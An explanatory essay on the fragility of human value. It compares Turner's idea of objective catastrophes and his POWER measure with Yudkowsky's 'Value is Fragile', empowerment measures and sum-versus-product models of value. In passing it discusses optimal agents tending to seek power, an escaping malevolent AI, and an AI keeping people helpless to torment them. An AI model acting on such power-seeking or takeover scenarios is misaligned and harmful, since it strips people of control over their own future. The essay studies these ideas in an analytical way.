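# Objective and value-specific catastrophes: is human value fragile?

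## Two kinds of catastrophe

The debate over the fragility of human value is about whether one further event or omission can still ruin the future of people who keep their resources, skills and freedom. Two writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have given answers that seem to conflict. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, argued in 2009 that the loss of one component of human values could leave the future with almost nothing of worth. Alex Turner, who studies how to keep AI systems from doing large-scale harm, argued in 2020 that people who keep their general ability to achieve things can go on to build something good, so most human catastrophes would be disasters for almost any agent. Both think in terms of decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, and their claims are hard to compare without a few of its terms.

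### Goals and the ability to achieve them

A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent wants more. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a set of notes on decision theory, uses utility to measure only how much an agent wants something to happen, not how much pleasure it brings. A mother who knowingly takes on hardship for someone else may therefore be raising her utility while her own welfare falls.

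To optimise is to choose the course of action that scores highest on some measure. Since nobody controls how everything turns out, the measure is usually expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, scales utilities from 0 to 1 and concedes that treating an agent as maximising expected utility is a substantive assumption. But the assumption concerns how the agent reasons from ends to means, so it is compatible with any ends.

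Attainable utility, Turner's central term, is how well an agent could achieve a given goal from its present situation if it acted as well as possible. For example, suppose a violinist wants only to play in public. An orchestra has offered her a post, which she rates at 0.6. She could instead tour alone, with an even chance of triumph (1) or near-failure (0.1), for an expected value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. Her attainable utility is 0.6 because the orchestra is the better plan. If the orchestra folds, her attainable utility drops only to 0.55, because she can still tour. If the government bans public music and her best remaining option rates 0.02, she loses nearly all her attainable utility.

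Tarsney writes the same quantity as a formula:

u(t) = max u(l), over all l in L(t)

Here t is the tree of choices and chance events that still lie ahead of the agent, and L(t) is the set of "lotteries", or probability distributions over final outcomes, that the agent can still bring about by following some strategy. Turner works mostly with reinforcement learning, where a reward function scores the situations an agent passes through. In that setting, attainable utility is the largest return, or accumulated reward, that the agent could collect from its present state onward. Both versions measure what the agent could achieve, so a violinist who stays in bed still has an attainable utility of 0.6 while the orchestra's offer stands.

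The last term is instrumental convergence, the tendency of very different goals to call for the same means. The standard statement, from Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), is that some things raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals (those an agent values for their own sake) and in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Survival is the obvious example because, as Tarsney notes, a dead agent can neither fetch coffee nor make paperclips. The literature's stock example of an arbitrary goal is an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible. Resources and information are also useful for a wide range of goals.

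Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, finds two claims in Bostrom's sentence. The first is that certain means would help with many goals, and the second is that agents will pursue those means. He allows that the first may be true but doubts that the second follows from it. Money would serve many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. His doubt matters a good deal for predictions about what AI systems will do, but much less for a classification of disasters, which needs only the first claim. An asteroid that destroys food, tools and bodies leaves agents helpless whether they are scrupulous or ruthless.

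### The asteroid

In his 2020 essay *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture*, Turner calls an event a catastrophe for an agent if it destroys the agent's ability to get what it wants. An objective catastrophe destroys that ability for many agents. (The conjecture itself is a further claim, about why AI systems with the wrong goals would tend to cause catastrophes.) Turner uses the example of an asteroid striking the Earth and works through its effects on humans, an AI and trout. The table gives each one's attainable utility for several goals.

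| Goal | Humans, before | AI, before | Trout, before | All three, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survive | high | high | high | low |
| Build red cubes | high | high | low | low |
| Look at blue things | high | high | high | low |
| Promote what humans value | high | high | low | low |

Trout could never build cubes or promote what humans value, so the asteroid leaves their figures on those two rows unchanged. Every other figure collapses. Each cell pairs an agent's capacities with a goal, which the agent need not hold. An AI scores high on the bottom row before the impact because it could promote what humans value, whether or not it wants to.

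For the same reason, the agents who lose out need not exist. In Turner's example, breaking a fish tank destroys a fish's ability to live in it, even if the tank held no fish. The asteroid likewise destroys the prospects of red-cube builders, even on a planet where nobody has ever wanted a red cube. One can test whether a catastrophe is objective by imagining agents with many different goals in the affected place and asking what each could still achieve.

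How much a catastrophe matters to an agent depends partly on where the agent is. *Deducing Impact* (Turner, 2019) uses the example of the sun exploding, which would matter to almost any agent on Earth but not at all to an alien near a distant star. The example also shows that a loss is always relative to what the agent expected. For people who had grown up expecting the explosion, the big news would be that it was not coming.

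Turner first separated events that matter to agents in general from events that matter only to agents with particular values in another 2019 essay, *Value Impact*. Readers asked in the comments how many agents count as "a lot", and one wondered about events that affect half of all agents, or a tenth. Turner declined to draw an exact line. He expects natural events to affect either a very high or a very low share of agents, and thinks the cases in between are mostly contrived, such as a device that shuts down every agent whose goal happens to begin with a zero when written in code. Another reader gave a more ordinary example, a non-transferable $100 gift voucher for a single chain of video-game shops, which helps more agents than a medal would and fewer than cash. The value of cash also depends on the circumstances, and Turner agreed with a third reader that it would be useless in an economy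 that traded in pebbles. Some intermediate cases are therefore realistic, but the definition has to classify events such as an asteroid strike or the death of everyone on Earth, which are far from borderline.

"A lot of agents" does not mean all agents, or all of any agent's goals. An agent that values every outcome equally loses nothing when the asteroid lands. Turner sets such agents aside as contrived, and adds that they would not do much anyway. A commenter on the 2020 essay pointed out that the asteroid would also achieve something people want, which is an end to torture. The commenter added that an AI whose goal was to hurt people could do far worse than an asteroid, and that calling both a catastrophe hides the difference. Turner accepted the point about severity but kept the word, since a catastrophe in his sense need not be the worst thing that could happen. He agreed that if a malevolent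 AI were about to escape, it would be better to release a paperclip maximiser first, although that would make a catastrophe all but certain.

### The tied shoe

Any event is a catastrophe for some utility function. Turner imagines an agent that finds value only in universes where nobody has ever tied a shoe. Once anyone ties a shoe, every future open to the agent has zero value, however much matter, energy and time it has, because no plan can change the past. He also supposes that all possible value in the universe might vanish if humans lost to an AI at the board game Go even once. He calls this idea rather silly, and uses it to ask whether human goals contain anything similar.

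These are value-specific catastrophes: they ruin the future for agents with particular goals and leave general ability intact. After the shoe is tied, a cube builder can build as many cubes as before. *Value Impact* gives a gentler example, in which robots who care only about collections of pebbles find that every pebble has turned into a block of obsidian, a change that would hardly matter to humans. The ban on public music that affects the violinist also belongs here, if nothing else happens, because a neighbour who wants to grow wheat can carry on as before. Her goal needs no bizarre clause about the history of the universe for the ban to be a catastrophe, because she wants only one thing. If Turner's formal models are a guide, most goals are less fragile than hers, since he remarks that in most of these models, most reward functions offer several ways to accumulate reward.

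In one of Turner's examples, a psychological trauma leaves every human unable to get what humans want, while trout and AI systems are unharmed. Turner argues that this catastrophe is not value-specific, even though it harms only humans, because the traumatised humans have also become worse at building red cubes, looking at blue things and staying alive. On his account, this general loss of ability shows that the human mind is fragile as a mechanism, regardless of what humans want.

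That answer requires a small adjustment to the definition, which referred to many agents, whereas the trauma harms only one species. Similarly, in another of Turner's examples, the sea floods a forest, and the deer lose their chance of survival while the fish gain one. The definition can cover such cases if we hold the agent's body and location fixed and vary only its goal. A traumatised human or a deer under water will do badly at any goal, but the agent that hates tied shoes would do perfectly well with a different one. If the trauma took away only the capacity to enjoy company, and left people as good as ever at cubes and survival, the loss would be specific to those who want to enjoy company.

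"Objective" here means "shared by many goals". One reader of *Value Impact* asked whether Turner meant how general an event's effect is across agents, rather than some objective state of the world, and Turner said yes. He makes no claim about moral truth. Another reader took the essay to imply that people's sovereignty over their own lives is more important than getting the particular things they want. That view may be defensible, but it is a judgement about what matters, and it does not follow from the observation that asteroids are bad for both cube builders and pebble collectors.

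### An event and an error in goals

Turner uses "power" to mean an agent's general ability to achieve goals, or roughly its attainable utility averaged over many possible goals. He concludes that humans who still have power can create value, since there do not seem to be arbitrary events that would ruin everything for them no matter what they did next. Most human catastrophes are therefore objective.

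In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argues that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it have reliably inherited the details of both human morals and the standards people use to revise them. He also argues that human value has more than one component whose loss alone would leave the future almost worthless.

Turner agrees with Yudkowsky that human values are complicated and fragile, and quotes his essay in support just before drawing his own conclusion. But he denies that humans' *attainable utility* is so delicate. Whether he can hold both positions depends on the arguments for each, but the two claims at least concern changes to different things.

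Turner keeps the human goal, H, fixed and considers an event such as an asteroid strike, a trauma or a lost game of Go. He then asks how far the attainable utility for H has fallen, and whether the attainable utility for most other goals has fallen too. Yudkowsky changes the goal. He supposes that whatever steers the future pursues another goal, G, which may match H in almost every respect, and asks how well the best future according to G would score according to H. His best-known example is a mind that has nearly all of human value except boredom, and that spends the rest of time replaying a single experience. No disaster has struck that mind's universe, and the mind has all the energy and skill it could use. If an agent with goal H had been in charge instead, it could have used them to achieve a very good future by H.

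## Measuring the general ability to achieve goals

Whether a catastrophe is objective depends on how it affects attainable utility across many goals, so classifying one requires choosing which goals to include and how much weight to give each. Turner's formal measure of power makes that choice explicit and is simple enough to calculate by hand in small cases.

### Averaging over goals

A Markov decision process is a mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step. At each step, the world is in some state and the agent picks an action. The state and action together determine how likely each next state is, regardless of earlier history. The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can from the states it passes through, though later rewards may count for less. The discount rate, γ, sets how much less. At γ = 0.9, a reward one step away counts 90% as much as an immediate one, and a reward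 two steps away counts 81% as much.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, keep the states and actions of such a process but leave the reward function open. They then ask how well an agent could do from a given state on average, if it might have any of a wide range of reward functions. They call the answer POWER:

POWER(s, γ, D) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V(s, γ, R) − R(s)]

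Here s is the agent's current state and R is one possible reward function. V(s, γ, R) is the agent's attainable utility for R from s, with later rewards discounted by γ. D is a probability distribution over reward functions, which sets the weight of each possible goal, and E is the average under those weights. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent gets that reward just for being in s. The discounts on all later steps add up to γ/(1 − γ), so the fraction at the front converts the total into an average per step. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, POWER does too.

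Turner and colleagues illustrate the measure with a distribution that draws each state's reward independently and uniformly from the range 0 to 1. In a dead end that the agent can never leave, it collects the same random reward forever, and POWER is 1/2. If the agent can either stay put or move permanently to a neighbouring state, it takes the better of two random rewards, and POWER is 2/3. From another state, the agent can visit a neighbour but must come straight back. POWER there is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), which is close to 2/3 for an agent that cares only about the next step. It falls to about 0.58 for a very patient agent, because the agent can spend only half its time in the neighbouring state even when that state is better.

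A dead end scores 1/2, even if it represents death, because goals drawn at random from this distribution give, on average, a value of 1/2 to whatever state the agent is stuck in. A score of 1/2 can therefore mean that the agent has no choices left, so the differences between scores are more informative than the scores themselves.

### Losing one option, or most of them

Suppose a patient agent can settle permanently in any of n final states, and the reward in each is an independent, uniform draw from 0 to 1. The chance that all n rewards fall below x is xⁿ, so the highest reward averages n/(n + 1).

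An asteroid that reduces the options from three to one therefore lowers expected attainable utility from 0.75 to 0.5. Closing one option out of ten lowers it only from 0.909 to 0.900. Nine times out of ten, the closed option was not the agent's favourite, so the agent loses nothing. If it was the favourite, the agent takes its second choice, which is worth about 0.09 less on average.

This arithmetic helps to explain Turner's remark that most reward functions offer several ways to accumulate reward. What he calls a deontological landmine is an arbitrary event that would ruin a future for an agent whatever followed it. For the loss of one option in ten to have that effect, the agent would have to find all nine remaining options nearly worthless. The chance that all nine score below 0.1 is one in a billion. (A reward function of this sort cannot express a hatred of tied shoes at all, unless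 each state carries a record of the past.)

But the result depends on the assumption that second choices are usually almost as good as first choices. Suppose instead that an agent's goal assigns a value of 1 to exactly one of the ten options and 0 to the rest, and that each option is equally likely to be the valued one. Closing a random option still removes the favourite in one case out of ten, but the runner-up is now worthless, so the agent has a 10% chance of losing everything and otherwise loses nothing. The violinist who wants only to play in public comes close to this case, although she could do so on more than one stage.

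| Options left out of ten | Average attainable utility, independent uniform rewards | Average attainable utility, one valued option |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.909 | 1.0 |
| 9 | 0.900 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.750 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.1 |

A disaster that eliminates seven of the ten options reduces the attainable utility of agents with independent rewards by less than a fifth on average, but leaves seven in ten of the single-minded agents with none. How objective a catastrophe is therefore depends on both the event and the distribution over goals.

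Turner and colleagues acknowledge that POWER is sensitive to the distribution over goals. A distribution that puts all its weight on the goal of being in the dead end gives the dead end more POWER than anywhere else. They respond by shuffling the rewards among the states and counting how many of the shuffled versions favour each state. For example, suppose the agent can settle in A or B from one state, and only in C from another. An agent that values only C would rather be in the second state, but an agent that values only A or only B would rather be in the first, so two of the three possible goals favour the state with more options. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that if one state's options include a copy of another's, then for any distribution over goals, at least as many of its shuffled versions favour the state with more options as favour the other.

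This proof is a step towards their theorems that optimal agents tend to seek power, and it also holds for single-minded goals. However, it covers only how many shuffled goals favour a state, not how much is lost under the rest, which could be 0.009 or everything. It also gives every shuffled version equal weight. Turner and colleagues note that some versions may be more likely than others, since AI designers usually try to give their systems good goals.

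### Leaving goals out

If choosing a distribution over goals is so awkward, perhaps a measure of ability should not mention goals. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, begin with the observation that most people would say it is better to own a corkscrew than not, even when they have no bottle to open. They measure this sort of preparedness by how much an agent's actions can affect what it later observes:

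Empowerment = max I(A; S)

A is the agent's action, or a sequence of actions, and S is what its sensors register afterwards. I(A; S) is the mutual information between them, the number of bits that the observation reveals about the action. The maximum runs over all the ways the agent might choose its actions, so empowerment measures potential influence, whether or not the agent uses it. If each action's outcome is certain, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes the agent can reach. Ten outcomes give 3.32 bits, nine give 3.17 and one gives 0. Salge and colleagues treat zero empowerment as equivalent to the agent's death, and 0 is a neater score for death than 1/2.

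Empowerment and expected attainable utility are therefore both higher when the agent has more final options, but they differ in more complicated cases. Turner and colleagues object that empowerment requires choosing how many steps ahead to look, and they construct a state whose empowerment depends on whether that number is odd or even. They also object that looking only at the end point misses the agent's control over what happens on the way, although they think a version based on whole sequences of events might solve this.

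Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, use a version of that kind, but it still has a more basic problem, which is that empowerment can be high when a person can't reach any of her goals. In their example, a robot decides what a person can do for the next three steps. It can let her play with a board of seven switches while blocking all four of her possible goals. She can flip one switch or none at each step, which allows 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 courses of events, or 9 bits of empowerment. Or the robot can freeze the switches and let her reach any goal she likes, which allows only 13 courses of events, or about 3.70 bits. A robot that maximised her empowerment would give her the switches. This is an extreme case, but Ruiz-Serra and colleagues found that the two kinds of measure often ranked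 states differently even in random simulated environments where every outcome was a possible goal.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) measures a person's power using explicit goals. A goal is a set of states that she might want the world to be in, and her capability for that goal is the probability that she would reach it if she tried, discounted for delay. Her power is the base-2 logarithm of the sum of these capabilities, after each is raised to an exponent greater than 1. The exponent is there because Heitzig and Potham think that reliable choices should count for more, and they suggest using 2. Someone who can be sure of attaining any one of k goals then has log₂ k bits of power, so two certain goals give 1 bit. Four goals with a 50% chance each give log₂(4 × 0.5²) = 0 bits.

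Heitzig and Potham also allow for human error, so extra options can reduce a person's power. Suppose she is twenty times as likely to pick the option she wants as any particular other one. If we leave delay aside, their formulas imply that her power peaks at about 2.4 bits with a menu of 19 options. With 100 options, she gets what she wants only 17% of the time, and her power falls to 1.5 bits. But her empowerment rises from 4.2 to 6.6 bits, because it doesn't account for her mistakes.

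The basic form of POWER also ignores mistakes, because it assumes the best possible plan. Turner and colleagues point out that under some policy their reader picks a winning lottery ticket, but nobody would say that the reader has the power to win the lottery. They therefore define another version, based on the best policy that the agent knows of. In their example there are five final states, two of which can each be reached only by a single action in an astronomically long list. With uniform rewards, an agent that acts at random scores 0.5. In the same environment, it scores 0.75 once it has learned to reach three of the states, and would score 0.833 if it ever learned to reach all five.

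This version fits the psychological trauma in Turner's 2020 essay, which damages people's ability to use their options without removing the options. A fault in a machine can have a similar effect. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe an interface that, 90% of the time, delivers whichever of two goals its user is pursuing. If someone secretly swaps the connections and the user carries on as before, she never gets what she wants, though both outcomes still occur.

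### Which goals should count

Somebody who knows nothing about an agent's goals might reasonably draw rewards independently and uniformly, since this distribution has maximum entropy, or the greatest uncertainty. But ignorance about goals does not tell us how to divide the world into options. Suppose nine of ten options are beach holidays and the tenth is a week in the mountains. Independent draws treat these as ten unrelated prospects, so losing the mountains lowers measured ability by 0.009. Someone who feels the same about every beach has only two distinct options, so losing the mountains lowers her measured ability from 0.667 to 0.5.

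Heitzig and Potham face the same difficulty when they draw up a list of goals. They require every state to belong to at least one goal, and they give all goals equal weight. An ambition listed as twenty variants can therefore count twenty times as much as one listed once. They warn that a bad choice of goals, or of the world model's level of detail, could lead to "wishful thinking" about how much power people have.

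Alternatively, we could average over the goals people actually have. In a related measure by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, the weights can represent either an observer's ignorance or the frequencies observed in a population. Heitzig and Potham suggest that an AI could start with no view about what people want and adjust the weights as it learns. Using people's actual goals makes the average more relevant to humans, but it also changes what "objective" means. Red-cube builders no longer count, and if most people wanted the same single thing, an event that destroyed it would count as an objective catastrophe. We would also need to know beforehand whether human goals have good second choices, which is much of what the measure was meant to help us find out.

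None of these justifications seems good enough to single out one distribution, but we don't need a single distribution to judge extreme events. An asteroid that kills everybody ruins nearly any goal that requires someone to be alive and working on it, whether that goal has ten good options or one. The ban on public music, however, is a catastrophe only if the distribution gives a lot of weight to people like the violinist. It seems sensible to call a catastrophe objective only if it would still count as a catastrophe after large changes in the distribution.

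Turner's remark about reward functions calls for similar caution. Even if most randomly drawn goals have a fallback option, human goals may not, because they weren't drawn at random. Turner needs separate reasons to think human values are robust, and he offers some.

### Goals that an asteroid serves

A commenter on Turner's essay noted that the asteroid does serve one common goal, preventing all torture. Suppose people could achieve this goal to a degree of 0.4 before the impact, because they can reduce torture but not end it. Afterwards the figure is 1, since the goal is satisfied even with nobody left to pursue it. If this is one of a hundred equally weighted goals, and the other ninety-nine fall from 0.8 to 0.1, the average still drops from 0.796 to 0.109. If the torture goal has half of the total weight, the average drops only from 0.6 to 0.55. So the asteroid's status also depends slightly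 on the distribution, although only a very lopsided distribution would change it.

Such gains are rarer than one might expect. An event that only removes options cannot raise attainable utility for any goal, because the best remaining plan was already available. For example, an agent that wants a world without red cubes gains nothing from an event that makes them impossible to build if it could already have prevented their construction. The asteroid helps with torture because it does something that people could not have done themselves.

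A measure of lost ability cannot also rank disasters by how bad they are, because it can give extinction and a worse outcome the same score. For example, an AI could keep people alive and helpless in order to hurt them. They would have as little choice as the asteroid's victims, so in both cases empowerment is 0 and POWER with uniform rewards is 1/2. Only people's actual preferences distinguish the two outcomes. If they rate extinction at 0, they may well rate endless torment at −100.

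The commenter objected to the word "catastrophe" because of this difference in severity. Turner defended it by arguing that outcomes can likewise be good without all being as good as possible. That seems fair, as long as nobody relies on the word to choose between disasters.

The same commenter suspected that the definition was really about humans losing control, which would happen even if a friendly AI took over. Turner answered that building a powerful agent that helps you get what you want does not destroy your ability to get it. This is true of attainable utility for people's current goals, but their power could still fall. If the AI helped people with everything they now want and blocked everything else, they would have little ability to pursue any other goals.

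## Whether a loss in one place or respect spoils the rest

Turner thinks human prospects are robust partly because much of what people care about seems to add up, at least roughly, over time and space. When something bad happens in one place, people elsewhere can still improve their own surroundings. He also thinks people have many potential sources of value, so they can fall back on others when one fails.

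Suppose the world consists of 100 equally good regions, and its value is the sum of theirs. Ruining one region then removes 1% of that value. Similarly, if friendship, music, knowledge and seven other goods each contribute a tenth of the total, a world that loses music keeps 90% of its value.

This sum counts how much each region matters but leaves out how the regions affect one another. If the ruined region made everyone's medicine, the total would fall by more than 1%. But that would be a loss of general ability, and it wouldn't show that human value is fragile.

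### Value as a product

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) ask how hard it would be for humanity, if it survives, to reach a future close to the best it could achieve. They suggest that the value of a future may be found by multiplying several fairly independent factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. A world of happy, free clones might then fall far short of the ideal because it lacked diversity.

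Shortfalls in individual factors reduce a product by a much larger proportion than they reduce a sum. Ten factors of 0.9 multiply to 0.35, and a single factor of zero makes the product zero. *No Easy Eutopia* includes an example with six factors: 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. Their average is 0.78, but their product is 0.021. Raising the 0.03 to 0.9 would raise the product to about 0.64.

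Moorhouse and MacAskill define such numbers using gambles. They set the value of extinction at 0 and the value of a "best feasible" future, one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, at 1. A future is worth 0.35 if it is exactly as good as a gamble with a 35% chance of a best feasible future and a 65% chance of extinction. They call a future worth more than 0.5 "mostly great".

Under this definition, the product model implies that a future reaching 90% of the ideal in each of ten respects is no better than a gamble that will probably end in extinction. Anyone who finds that hard to believe could keep the model's ranking of futures but replace its values with the tenth root of the product, which gives this future a value of 0.9. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that the more relaxed answer is more intuitive, but they distrust that intuition, partly because people who get what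 they hoped for tend to adjust to it and then notice how much better things could be. However, taking the root makes no difference if a factor is missing altogether, because any root of zero is zero.

How rare good futures are also depends on how the factors vary. Moorhouse and MacAskill draw each factor independently and uniformly from the range 0 to 1. With five factors, the average product is about 0.03, and even the 99.9th percentile is only 0.48. By their definitions, about 0.6% of these futures would be mostly great. If no factor could fall below 0.8, more than nine in ten would be. If the five factors always took the same value, perhaps because a society's wisdom affected them all equally, 13% would be. Mostly great futures are therefore rare in this model in large part because Moorhouse and MacAskill assume that the factors are independent and that each is as likely to be near zero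 as near one.

### Easygoing and fussy views

Moorhouse and MacAskill also give an argument that does not rely on the product model. They call a moral view fussy if it implies that mostly great futures are very unlikely (say, below 1% probability) unless people try harder than they do today to bring about whatever is best. They call a view more easygoing if it implies that such futures are likelier.

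On some views, achievable value has no ceiling and grows in proportion to resources. The standard example is total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by their sum of wellbeing. These views are additive over space in the way Turner has in mind, yet Moorhouse and MacAskill find them fussy. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that humanity could affect 20 billion galaxies, so a perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the possible value. Even a civilisation that used every galaxy might fall far short, because the best use of matter and energy may produce much more value per unit than nearly all other uses.

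This is consistent with Turner's argument. On an additive view, one galaxy out of 20 billion adds almost nothing to the total value, so losing one matters as little as settling only one achieves. Turner asks what people could still do with their resources, whereas Moorhouse and MacAskill ask what people would probably do with them.

The claim about the best use of resources needs more support than the claim about galaxies. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that wealth, city sizes and scientific citations all have fat-tailed distributions, in which a few cases are vastly larger than the typical one. They also mention a survey in which over half the respondents rated their most intense experience as at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But intensity is not the same as value, and value per unit of resources need not be distributed like wealth. They add that uncertainty about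 the tail is enough to justify a fat-tailed expectation. That may be so, but whatever anyone expects, a civilisation that misses the best use will lose little if that use is only slightly better than ordinary ones.

A ceiling on value might make a view easygoing, since a civilisation could get close to the ceiling with a fraction of its resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that this doesn't hold if the ceiling applies to the whole universe and the universe contains a great many alien civilisations. Humanity could then change the total by only a tiny proportion. A smooth curve is almost straight over a short stretch, so value would again grow in proportion to humanity's resources.

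But whether the stretch is short enough depends on the curve. Let x be the amount of good in the universe, and suppose that aliens contribute 1,000 units and humanity can add at most ten. On the curve x/(x + 1), humanity's first unit adds about 10% of the value that all ten would add, as Moorhouse and MacAskill's argument predicts. On the curve 1 − e⁻ˣ, which has the same ceiling, the first unit adds 63%, however much the aliens contribute. The value of humanity's whole contribution would be extremely small in absolute terms, but most of it would be easy to secure. So a ceiling on the value of the universe does not always make a view fussy.

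Other views put the ceiling on the difference humanity makes. Moorhouse and MacAskill object that such a view can rank one option above a second, even when the second gives the universe at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value. Leaving this objection aside, they find that much depends on how the view combines good and bad things.

One method applies a ceiling to the goods and a matching floor to the bads, and adds the results. Suppose a happy society in a single solar system gets more than halfway to the ceiling. If a civilisation spread over 10²² stars uses one part in 10²² of its resources for bad things, it creates a solar system's worth of them. That takes it more than halfway to the floor, so its total is less than half the ceiling no matter how good the rest is. Moorhouse and MacAskill think such a view puts obsessive weight on eliminating bads. But a solar system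 full of misery is terrible, however small a share of the total it is, and it seems reasonable to give it a lot of weight.

The other method subtracts the bads from the goods before applying the ceiling. This is the only clearly easygoing view that Moorhouse and MacAskill find, and they think it has odd implications. If the goods and bads of millions of galaxies exactly cancel out, adding one happy solar system raises the total from the level of extinction to mostly great. If the view has no floor, it may also favour extinction, since a small chance of a terrible future could outweigh a large chance of a wonderful one. Multiplying average wellbeing by a function of population size that levels off would avoid the sudden jump, because one more solar system would hardly change either number, but this version might still favour extinction.

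People who are unsure which view is right might average the values that different views give a future. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine someone equally confident in three views, which value a pleasant utopia confined to our solar system at 0.0001, 0.8 and 0.8. The average is 0.53, just enough to count as mostly great. They reject this method because it assumes that the gap between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on all three views. Someone who learned that the universe was a billion times larger than she had thought would then have to cut the unbounded view's weight to about a billionth of what it was when judging projects of a fixed size. The methods they prefer give unbounded views more influence, which makes the combined verdict fussy again.

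Their argument makes it hard to assume that a very good future would be close to the best one. Their further conclusion, that few plausible views are easygoing, is less secure because it depends on the fat tail and the shape of the curve. They also accept that a future worth less than half of the best could still be wonderful in absolute terms, so showing that a view is fussy does not show that most futures would be nearly worthless.

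### Local damage and shared errors

Sums and products can both be right if they apply at different levels. Neither Turner nor Moorhouse and MacAskill give the following example, but it combines their two models. Divide the world into 100 regions and score each one from 0 to 1 on ten dimensions, such as happiness, freedom and friendship. Multiply the ten scores within each region to get the region's value, and then average over the regions:

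V = (1/100) × Σ (xᵣ₁ × xᵣ₂ × … × xᵣ₁₀), summed over every region r

If every score starts at 1, ruining one region leaves 99% of the value, but removing one dimension everywhere leaves nothing.

Removing a dimension also changes 100 scores, while ruining a region changes only ten, so the table includes other ways of reducing 100 scores to zero. Its last column uses a different formula, which first averages each dimension over the regions and then multiplies the ten averages. That formula would suit goods that the world needs somewhere but not in every region.

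| Damage | Scores reduced to zero | Value if each region needs every dimension | Value if only the world as a whole does |
|---|---|---|---|
| One region loses everything | 10 | 99% | 90% |
| Ten regions lose everything | 100 | 90% | 35% |
| Every region loses one dimension, with ten regions losing each | 100 | 0% | 35% |
| Every region loses the same dimension | 100 | 0% | 0% |

The two formulas disagree about scattered damage, but on both of them the loss of the same dimension everywhere is total.

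It also matters whether the regions fail independently. Suppose each dimension has an independent 10% chance of failing in each region. On average, about 35 regions will keep all ten dimensions, and the chance that none will is less than one in a billion billion. Now suppose that one decision per dimension applies to every region, with the same 10% chance of error. The expected value is still 35%, but the chance of losing everything is now 65%.

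Human prospects could therefore be robust to local events, such as floods and most wars, but fragile to an error that every region shares. A mistake in a goal that guides a whole civilisation is an error of this kind. Some events are shared too, such as the trauma that strikes every human in Turner's essay.

Whether a shared loss lowers attainable utility depends on its cause. If music is missing only because whoever runs the 100 regions doesn't care for it, an agent who did care could bring it back, but nobody could restore what music gave people if everyone had gone permanently deaf.

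### Separate goods and organic unities

In the combined example, regions contribute to the total separately, but dimensions within a region do not. Decision theorists call this sort of independence "separability". As *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains, preferences are strongly separable if the ranking of options never depends on the attributes those options share. Gérard Debreu proved in 1960 that, for three or more attributes and given some technical conditions, a sum of scores, one for each attribute, can represent a person's preferences if and only if those preferences are strongly separable.

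A product passes this test as long as every factor is above zero. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, so ranking futures by the product gives the same order as ranking them by that sum. The product and the sum therefore differ only in how they treat gambles. Separability fails at zero, because more happiness normally makes a world better but adds nothing if another factor is zero.

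Turner's claim that value adds up over time and space requires us to consider times and people separately. Broome's *The value of living longer* compares two populations that each have exactly two people alive at every moment, all with the same constant wellbeing. In one of them, people live twice as long. The populations look the same when compared moment by moment, yet the one with longer lives seems better. If longevity has value of its own, we cannot judge moments separately. An event that killed everybody halfway through their lives and immediately replaced them with equally happy people would be a disaster, even though wellbeing would be the same at every moment.

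Broome thinks we can plausibly value lives separately, because the goodness of a population seems to depend only on how well each person's life goes. Equality is an apparent exception, since it is a relation between people. Broome replies that inequality is bad because it is unfair to individuals, so it already counts as part of their wellbeing. He warns that this kind of reply needs a justification for each value. One could assign everyone an equal share of the value of biodiversity, but that would not show that biodiversity was part of anyone's wellbeing. If Broome is right, Turner's additivity is plausible across regions with different inhabitants, but not across moments within a life. Temkin (2009) likewise argues that adding up is often a deeply implausible way to value a single life.

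The best-known argument against adding up the values of parts comes from the philosopher G. E. Moore. In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), he argues that the value of a whole bears no regular proportion to the sum of the values of its parts. For example, he thinks a beautiful object has little or no value if nobody is aware of it, and awareness by itself may not be worth much either, but awareness of a beautiful object is very valuable. Moore calls such wholes organic.

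The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005) gives the value of a whole as a + b + c, where a and b are the values of the parts on their own and c is the value added by combining them. If awareness is worth 1 and its object 0 on their own, and combining them adds 20, removing the object reduces the total from 21 to 1. Moore also considered the possibility that nothing has any value without pleasure, even though other things add to the value once pleasure is present. Pleasure would then work like a factor in a product, and a world without it would have no value.

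Not everyone accepts organic unities. *Organic Unities* (Heathwood 2013) discusses the claim that a life that steadily improves is better than one that steadily declines, even if the good and bad days add up to the same total. Critics reply that improvement is merely useful, perhaps because it makes people more hopeful. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz considers the view that happiness is good in the virtuous but not in the vicious. He suggests that we can account for this by adding a further value to the list, getting what one deserves. He treats additivity as a constraint on how we should describe values, rather than as a discovery about them.

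Adding entries to the list may preserve the sum, but it doesn't make the future less fragile. If "awareness of beauty" gets its own entry, worth 20, then a world that loses all beautiful objects loses that entry too. Fragility depends on how much value disappears when one thing is lost, and that amount is the same with or without the extra entry.

### Diminishing returns and substitutes

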